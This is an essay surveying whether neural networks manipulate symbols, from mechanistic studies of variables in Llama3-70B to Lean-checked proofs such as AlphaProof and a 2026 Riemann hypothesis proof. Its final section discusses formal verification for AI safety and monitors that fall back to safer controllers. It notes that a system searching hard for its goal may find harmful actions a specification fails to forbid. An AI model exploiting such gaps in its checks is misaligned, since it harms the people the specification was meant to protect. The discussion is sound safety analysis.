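In June 2025 several of the same researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles of increasing length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, for which Vera and Simon had written a program that needed no plan. The models solved it with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero as disks were added, even when the researchers supplied the procedure. With n disks the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time. A system that can follow the procedure but makes occasional errors would therefore show a sharp fall in accuracy. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply that the longest answers ran into the models' output limits, and that some of the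 test's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

The failures are still informative, since Vera and Simon's program would have solved the puzzle at any length. However, they are a poor guide to current models. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, on problems far harder than the one about counting kiwis. By 2026 models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and given a long puzzle, they can write a short program instead of listing a thousand moves. These results contradict the general conclusion that such networks cannot reason formally, although a model that can prove theorems is still sometimes misled by an irrelevant remark.

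### Built in or learned?

In June 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued in the magazine Noema that the symbolic and connectionist camps no longer disagreed about whether intelligent machines need to manipulate symbols, but about where the ability comes from. Browning and LeCun thought a network could learn it from experience, much as people learn algebra or logic. In August, Gary Marcus replied in the same magazine that the machinery for manipulating symbols probably had to be there from the start. Marcus later wrote with Lenat about combining language models with Cyc.

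In 1999 Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old babies sequences of syllables with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", or ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The babies then heard new syllables, and they paid more attention when the pattern changed. Since the syllables were new, the babies could not have relied on memories of particular sounds. Those who had heard ABA seemed to have learned something like "the third syllable is the same as the first", whatever the syllables were. Marcus took this as a sign of symbol manipulation. But the babies had already had seven months of experience, so the experiment cannot show that they were born with this ability.

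Researchers can examine and alter a network much more thoroughly than they can a baby, so they can study how the network solves the same task.

### How Llama3-70B completes a pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama3-70B, an open-weights language model, on the ABA and ABB patterns. Each prompt contained two complete examples and one incomplete one, all made from randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. After "cat moon cat", "pen river pen" and "lamp fish", for example, the correct continuation is "lamp". The model was right 95% of the time.

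Each layer of such a model contains many attention heads. A head decides which earlier positions in the text matter at the current position and copies some information from them. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head that together complete the pattern:

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words within an example. At the second "cat", they look back to the first "cat" and pass on where it stood, but little about what the word was. The result acts as a variable, A, meaning roughly "same as the first word". In "moon cat cat" they would produce B instead.
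2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* work at the end of the prompt. They look at the last word of each complete example, find that it was an A both times, and predict that an A comes next.
3. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* look for the A of the incomplete example and fetch the actual word, "lamp".

A head could carry this information without the model using it. To test for cause and effect, Yang and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts and copied the output of chosen heads from one run into the other. A pair might look like this:

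| | First example | Second example | Incomplete example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (ABA) | cat moon cat | pen river pen | lamp fish | lamp |
| Prompt 2 (ABB) | moon cat cat | river pen pen | fish lamp | lamp |

Each complete example ends with the same word in prompt 1 as in prompt 2, and the two prompts have the same correct answer. If a head stored only words, moving its output from prompt 2 to prompt 1 should change nothing. If it stored the variable, the model should follow the ABB pattern on prompt 1 and answer "fish", which was not the correct answer to either prompt.

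Before choosing a word, a language model gives every possible word a score. Yang and colleagues measured how far the swap moved the scores towards the new answer:

effect = (fish − lamp after the swap) − (fish − lamp before the swap)

Suppose "lamp" scores 9 and "fish" 4 before the swap, and they score 6 and 7 afterwards. The score of "fish" minus that of "lamp" rises from −5 to 1, so the effect is 1 − (−5) = 6, and the model now answers "fish". Few heads had large effects of this kind, and those were in the early and middle layers, as the three-step account predicts. For the retrieval heads, which are in later layers, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and changed only the order of the last two words. Swapping the output of these heads changed which word the model produced.

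Yang and colleagues also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for all three kinds of head. When they switched off unimportant heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much.

These results are strong evidence that the model uses something like variables on this task. The variable can stand for any word, which resembles the freedom Newell and Simon required of a symbol. Fetching the word that goes with a variable is much like following an address in list processing, a comparison Yang and colleagues make. But the task is tiny, and it doesn't show that the model can build expressions of any size or that it has symbols for its own processes, both of which the 1976 definition requires.

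The variables were not perfectly abstract either. When Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the first two kinds of head, the patterns for A were mostly alike whatever the word was, but they still carried some information about the word. A variable in LISP works the same way whatever its value. The information left in the patterns might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. People's reasoning also depends on the subject, for example when they accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion.

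### Varied data and the emergence of variables

Llama3-70B was already trained when researchers looked for these heads, so in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained much smaller networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, varying the data and the network design. Each prompt had one complete example and one incomplete one.

To detect variables, Li and Webb recorded the network's average activity at the last word of the complete example, separately for ABA and ABB prompts. In new ABA prompts, they then subtracted the ABA average from the activity at that position and added the ABB average, leaving the words unchanged. If the network used an abstract pattern, it should now give the answer that ABB would require. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which this happened.

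| What Li and Webb varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of different words | 100 | 5% | 500 | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The networks trained on only 200 examples failed to learn the task. The network trained with 100 words and two rules did well on new prompts, but its flip rate was only 5%. It relied instead on statistics about particular words. After much longer training, it changed to a solution with a high flip rate.

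Another experiment showed a weakness of the statistical solution. Li and Webb assigned half of the words only to role A during training and the other half only to role B, then swapped the two groups for the test. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed because they had learned which words filled which role, but networks with a large vocabulary still answered correctly. The failure looks like a small-scale example of brittleness, since the networks pass ordinary tests but fail when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar role.

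The design of the network mattered much less. Even attention, which compares words with one another, was not essential for detecting that two words are the same. Li and Webb removed it, along with everything else specific to transformers, and trained a plain network of stacked layers. This network took about twice as many steps to learn the task, but it reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs.

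For these patterns, Browning and LeCun were right that a network can learn to use variables without special machinery for them. The network needs data varied enough that memorising facts about particular words doesn't work. This doesn't show how children learn to do so, since they hear far less language than a network reads. People also still have a role in choosing the data. Li and Webb generated every training prompt from a rule, as Lake and Baroni had generated their invented languages from grammars.

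The flip rate is a less demanding test than it sounds, because with two rules the network needs to carry only one yes-or-no fact from the example to the answer, and that barely counts as a symbol. Li and Webb found only the first of Llama3-70B's three kinds of head in their own networks. Those networks instead applied the rule by gradually rotating the pattern of activity until the right word was in the position from which the network reads its answer. How the plain network applies the rule is still unknown.

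Li and Webb's second task comes closer to symbol structures. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall", so it must keep track of which description belongs to which person. It does this by adding one abstract label to the patterns for "Bob" and "tall", and a different one to those for "Alice" and "friendly". Smolensky had chosen the roles himself and joined words to them by multiplication, whereas this network learned how to join words during training, without anyone specifying a method. Flip rates again reached 100% with varied data, but fell to 44% when each word always filled the same role in training.

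### Do single neurons have single meanings?

These findings concern patterns spread over many units, or neurons. Chalmers had argued that no single unit in a typical connectionist network represents anything on its own. Researchers who study language models have mostly agreed, because a network has to deal with far more concepts than it has units.

Keller and Eisenmann report, however, that some neurons become active for specific concepts, so training can produce at least some parts with a clear meaning without anyone defining them in advance. Such neurons help people understand a network, but they don't make it a symbol system. The edge detectors in a vision network also each have a single function, but they don't combine into anything like "dogs chase cats". Neurons with clear meanings also don't make a network nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, which depends on how strongly its parts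 affect one another.

The evidence on larger parts is mixed. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits, groups of heads that carry out a task together. One circuit works out who receives something. If John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody, the circuit supplies "Mary". Small changes to the sentence's grammar can break the circuit, but the same heads also appear in other tasks, so the heads look more like stable parts than the circuits do.

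### Symbols in the problem or in the machine

Griffiths and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from this research than Nilsson did. They rely on the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations the system uses, and the implementation level describes its physical parts. For instance, aerodynamics explains why wings can lift a bird, while feathers and muscles explain how the bird flies.

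On this view, symbols belong in the description of the problem. A network that learns to write English has to approximate English grammar, but that doesn't mean it contains a grammar. For decades, the main evidence that people think in symbols was that they combine ideas systematically, produce new sentences and learn from few examples. Networks now do much the same, so Griffiths and colleagues argue that such behaviour can no longer show that the steps of human thought are symbolic. They concede that language models still need trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 10 to 100 million.

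This is a good argument against inferring symbols from behaviour, and it applies to Nilsson's forecast. It is weaker against Yang and colleagues, who examined the steps inside the network. They think their findings partly vindicate the claim that abstract thought needs symbol processing, whether learned or innate. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Griffiths and colleagues allow that networks may produce these behaviours by implementing symbol systems. Taylor Webb is an author of both papers.

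Paul Rosenbloom, a former colleague of Newell's, drew another conclusion in 2023, when he proposed the hybrid version of the hypothesis, which counts neural networks as symbol systems. He accepts that symbols remain sufficient for intelligence in the weak sense that a symbol system can in principle imitate a neural network. But Newell and Simon had also relied on the practical success of symbolic programs, and Rosenbloom thinks this no longer supports their claim, because numerical processing has worked better for so many tasks. He gives up the part of the sufficiency claim that made it interesting, and he seems right to do so. Looking inside language models cannot test his version, though, because they are symbol systems by its definition.

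The disagreement between the other two readings is easier to test, provided it is clear when a network's internal state represents something. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it makes the system's behaviour reliable across small changes in circumstances, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone uses it to navigate, but not when someone uses it to soak up spilled milk.

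Yang and colleagues' variables do well by this standard on the ABA task, since swapping them changes the answer in the way their supposed meaning predicts. Yetman's conditions apply to representations in general, though, and a thermometer reading could meet them. To count as symbols, the variables would also have to combine freely into larger structures, as Touretzky required. The obvious next step is to look for the three kinds of attention head in longer problems, such as the kiwi problem.

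Another test would be to write the three steps as an ordinary program and see how well it predicts a model's answers, including the wrong ones. If the mistakes look random, the program describes the mechanism well. If they depend on which words fill the pattern, symbols only approximate what the network does, as Smolensky thought. Yang and colleagues' variables retain a trace of the word, which suggests that he was at least partly right.

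A third kind of evidence would come from training networks on different data. Language, computer code and mathematics are products of symbol users, so symbols inside a language model might only reflect its training data. Researchers have begun to train networks on the amount of language a child hears, or on video from cameras that children wear. According to Griffiths and colleagues, these networks do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. If networks trained mainly on sights and sounds came to act intelligently and developed variables, that would support Newell and Simon's necessity claim much more than another language model could. If they acted just as intelligently but nobody could find variables in them, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

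## Neural networks that write symbols for programs to check, 2024 to 2026

Yang and colleagues needed experiments to find variables inside Llama3-70B. A neural network can also write out its symbols as a proof or program, which ordinary software can then check or run. Since 2024, neural networks combined with such software have proved theorems much harder than any that hand-written provers such as EQP could prove.

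### Two lines of Lean

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, whose own main reason for choosing it is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that has already passed Lean's checks. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
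  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that, for any two propositions p and q, a proof h of "p and q" gives a proof of "q and p". The second line constructs that proof by taking h apart and putting the halves together in the opposite order. If someone wrote the halves in their original order, Lean would report an error because a proof of p would appear where a proof of q is required. As in Newell and Simon's algebra, only the form matters, so p can be about prime numbers or the weather.

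A small core program, called the kernel, makes the final check of a proof, so the proof's author doesn't have to be reliable. This suits neural networks, which produce both good ideas and nonsense.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Trieu Trinh and colleagues described Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry in *Nature* in January 2024. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine. The engine applies rules about angles, lengths and ratios to a geometry problem until it reaches the goal or finds no new facts. Often it fails to reach the goal because the proof needs a point missing from the original diagram. There are infinitely many points to choose from, so the language model proposes one, and the engine tries again with the larger diagram. This repeats until the engine completes the proof or reaches the time limit.

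Suppose the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. The model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match and the engine can complete the proof. (Pappus managed without D, by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image.)

The model learned from no human proofs. A program generated random diagrams, and the engine deduced everything it could from them and traced each conclusion back to the points it depended on. If a proof used a point that the conclusion could be stated without, the model practised proposing that point. About 9 million of the 100 million training examples were of this kind. Trinh and colleagues then tested the system on 30 olympiad problems:

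| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Engine with the language model | 25 |
| Average olympiad gold medallist | 25.9 |

The same engine did the deducing in the first three rows, so the difference between 18 and 25 is good evidence that learning what to add helped. Earlier provers struggled with the mutilated checkerboard because they had no good way to introduce a new symbol, such as one for colour. AlphaGeometry learned to introduce new points, but people chose its vocabulary of points, lines and circles.

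AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, works in Lean, so it can try other kinds of mathematics. Lean shows what remains to be proved. A network suggests the next step and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a search like AlphaZero's selects which suggestions to pursue. Whenever the search finds a complete proof, Lean checks it and the network trains on it. Lean's check plays the same role in training as the result of a game did for AlphaZero.

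People had written far too few problems in Lean to train AlphaProof, so a language model translated about a million math problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still learn from them because Lean checks a proof against the statement as written. AlphaProof also tried to disprove statements, so false ones were useful too.

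At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved one. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind's full account appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, according to Lean's website.

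### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's language model, Claude, and published the result on 20 November 2026. Bernhard Riemann put forward the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself has no value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This limits how irregularly the primes can occur. A standard estimate gives 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that for any x above 2,657 the estimate is off by less than

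√x × ln x / 8π

which is about 550 when x is one million.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's announcement. Its timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a much simpler setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

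He gives one example. A known argument for a simpler relative of the hypothesis relies on functions with repeated zeros, which have no easy equivalent among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, an operation from advanced number theory. Claude suggested that a sum of length X needed a chain of length √X, so a sum of length one million would need a chain of length 1,000. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. The proof was therefore a collaboration. Someone less expert might never have reached the right starting point, but several of the decisive ideas seem to have come from the model.

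Alpöge released the proof only in Lean. It has about 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
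2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Lean's kernel and several checkers written by other people, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false proof. This precaution was sensible because Lean itself had had a bug that could have let false proofs through (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Checking the proof also took much less time than finding it, and one independent checker finished in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

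On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, which also cover a generalisation of the hypothesis to related functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted the shorter version on 26 November.

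Understanding the proof takes longer. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it did not fully prove. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argued in *The Industrialization of Noise*, just before Alpöge's announcement, that a proof becomes mathematical knowledge only once people have read, criticised and absorbed it. They are right that checking a proof doesn't explain it, but the checks settle whether the theorem is true.

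### Marcus and the Python interpreter

Within days of the 2024 olympiad result, Gary Marcus presented AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as examples for the whole field in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024). A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbol manipulation. Marcus made a broader claim a year later in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025).

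Marcus argued that neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, while symbolic programs do the opposite, so an intelligent system needs both. OpenAI's model o3 could write a Python program and have an interpreter run it. The interpreter is purely symbolic, so Marcus counted the combination as neurosymbolic, and he quoted the AI researcher François Chollet in support of this definition. Such combinations also performed better. Without code, ChatGPT drew a small crossword in which the word it listed as REACT read RCRCT, while o3 could build correct grids with code. xAI's Grok 4 did much better on a set of very hard exam questions when it had tools. Marcus concluded that the companies had quietly adopted an approach that Geoffrey Hinton had compared to adding electricity to a petrol engine.

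The examples show that running code helps, but the network determines when to write a program, generates its variables and steps, and processes the result. People designed Python and deliberately connected it to the model, but Python is a general-purpose language. Nobody wrote a list of symbols for crosswords the way MYCIN's developers had to write one for infections. Marcus's evidence therefore supports using symbols much more than it supports designing them by hand.

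The programs a network writes are also weak evidence about what happens inside it. Clancey had warned against confusing structures in the brain with the things people write and read, and the same caution applies to a model and its Python programs. OpenAI's and Google's gold-medal systems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wrote their proofs in English, without a proof assistant. A model connected to an interpreter meets Newell and Simon's 1976 definition of a physical symbol system, since it can create, change and run symbol structures. It therefore can't be a counterexample to their hypothesis, but it also doesn't show that intelligence requires such structures.

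Neither side has changed its position much. Scientific American quotes Rich Sutton as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", and reports that LeCun considers neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way neural networks learn. Sutton objects to manual work, so his criticism applies better to AlphaGeometry's hand-written engine than to a program that a model writes.

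Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, still find that large models struggle to reason reliably with symbols. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus gives a stronger example of combining networks with symbolic programs, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. He describes a central part of it as largely one big if-then structure with 486 branch points, inside an ordinary program loop. Here a fixed symbolic program controls the network, whereas in o3 the network controlled when to call the interpreter. This shows that engineers still want predictable rules around a model, though we can learn little from the branch points about how the model itself solves a programming problem.

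The Riemann proof did not change Marcus's mind. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the result amazing but attributes much of it to Alpöge, to Lean and to Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that took hundreds or even thousands of people years to write. He compares the result to Deep Blue's chess victory, which did not carry over to much else. He had raised the same possibility about OpenAI's October manuscripts in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), where he complained that the company had not explained whether Lean was used to search for proofs or only to check them afterwards.

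That question is fair to ask about the Riemann proof too. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that Lean may have done more to verify the proof than to supply its ideas. Marcus also complained that the proof, at 250,000 pages, was hardly elegant, but that complaint became much weaker three days later, when the short version appeared.

Marcus has a better point about subjects other than mathematics, because mathematics has an automatic test for success and medicine or business usually does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky nearly agrees with him about where the methods can work. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that they should extend to "anything you can definitely test". Marcus thinks this leaves out most of what matters. Yudkowsky is far more alarmed by the result and worries that the methods will extend to improving AI itself.

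### AlexNot

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Nicky Case and Nora Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a purely symbolic program that tackles the ARC-AGI puzzles without a neural network. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary neural network training.

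AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Suppose a puzzle has three pairs of 10 by 10 grids in ten colours, and each "after" grid is the mirror image of its "before" grid. Listing the colours of the three "after" grids takes 300 × log₂ 10, or about 1,000 bits. If "flip left to right" is one of 64 basic operations in the programming language, naming it takes six bits. Both descriptions fit the examples, but only the program can also be applied to a fourth grid.

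To find such programs, AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies its candidates and keeps the ones that best combine accuracy with brevity. Pattern-matchers for concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and sameness, guide the search. This is heuristic search much as Newell and Simon described it. (Claude helped with the code, so a neural network did contribute something.)

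AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public test puzzles (13.33%) in ARC-AGI-2, a harder 2025 version of the test. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035, or less than half a cent for the whole set. Combined with NVARC, the neural network system that won the 2025 contest with about 24%, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. That is a gain of roughly seven percentage points, if the two sets of hidden puzzles were equally hard.

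ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. ARC Prize normally tests commercial models on puzzles it keeps from the public, so this score and AlexNot's are not strictly comparable, but that difference could hardly explain a gap of more than 80 points. AlexNot shows that a symbolic program can solve some unfamiliar problems very cheaply. But the puzzles' designers deliberately limited them to a few basic concepts, which made it much easier to choose suitable concepts by hand. Case and Danger themselves don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

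### What a checked proof guarantees

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Around 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But in about 38 of 290 cases the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. For example, one manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

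Even a statement that looks right can be wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but will never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because a valid proof will then pass. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* does this on purpose, in small files that seem to prove statements like 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the files pass every automatic check, and only reading the definitions reveals the trick.

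The Riemann proof is fairly safe from this problem because its main theorems take only twenty-odd lines to state and many people have read them. But Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that two of the statements about related functions each depend on a single strict inequality to exclude real zeros that would make the statement false.

Other statements are much longer. In November 2026 a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. AI also wrote the definitions, which take about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had met nobody who had carefully checked all of them. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, because a wrong definition of a group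 on the list would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false.

### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed a design with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes count as harmful. A verifier proves that the system avoids those outcomes in the modelled world, or at least that their probability stays below some limit. The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme along these lines.

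Consider a robot arm that moves at speed v and can slow down at a rate a. Once it brakes, it travels this much further:

v² / 2a

A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second stops in 25 centimetres if it brakes at 2 metres per second per second. If it always brakes when a person is 50 centimetres away, one can prove that it stops in time. But if wear reduces the braking rate to 0.8 metres per second per second, the arm needs 62.5 centimetres and hits the person. The proof is still valid, but its world model assumes a braking rate that the arm no longer has.

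In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson made the general objection that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that for most of the dangers people worry about, nobody has a model precise enough to prove anything useful. Supporters of the proposal already accept that a guarantee holds only relative to the model. They can include uncertainty in the model and have a monitor switch to a simpler, safer controller when observations stop matching the predictions. This would probably deal with worn brakes, since engineers know that brakes wear and can measure the wear.

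Harm is harder to define than braking distance. A specification might forbid a robot arm to strike anyone, but the arm could still spill hot oil on somebody. MYCIN's advice on cholera went wrong because it had no symbol for death, and no proof about its rules would have revealed the omission. Writing a specification requires choosing in advance which concepts matter and what can affect what, and hand-designed symbols have failed at this before. The consequences could be worse here, because a system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal is more likely to find harmful actions that the specification doesn't forbid.

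By the end of 2026, AI had produced a checked proof of 17 million lines, so the verifier looks much more feasible than it did in 2024, when it was reasonable to think that the proofs themselves would be the main obstacle. The world model and the specification have benefited less because, as Marcus says of the Riemann proof, formal verification is straightforward in mathematics but difficult elsewhere.

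Models could also write the specifications. They already write thousands of lines of mathematical definitions, and they could list hot oil and many other cases that an engineer would miss. This would remove most of the manual work, but someone would still have to check whether the specification matches what people want. Axiom's definitions could be tested indirectly, because mathematicians already knew which theorem should come out true. A safety specification has no such test, and a successful proof is no evidence that it is complete, because leaving out a kind of harm makes the proof easier.

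A network could instead learn from examples what people regard as harmful, as networks learned to recognise digits without anyone describing a loop. The specification would then rule out any outcome the network classifies as harmful. A proof could establish that no such outcome occurs, but a harmful outcome that the network misclassified as safe would still satisfy the specification.
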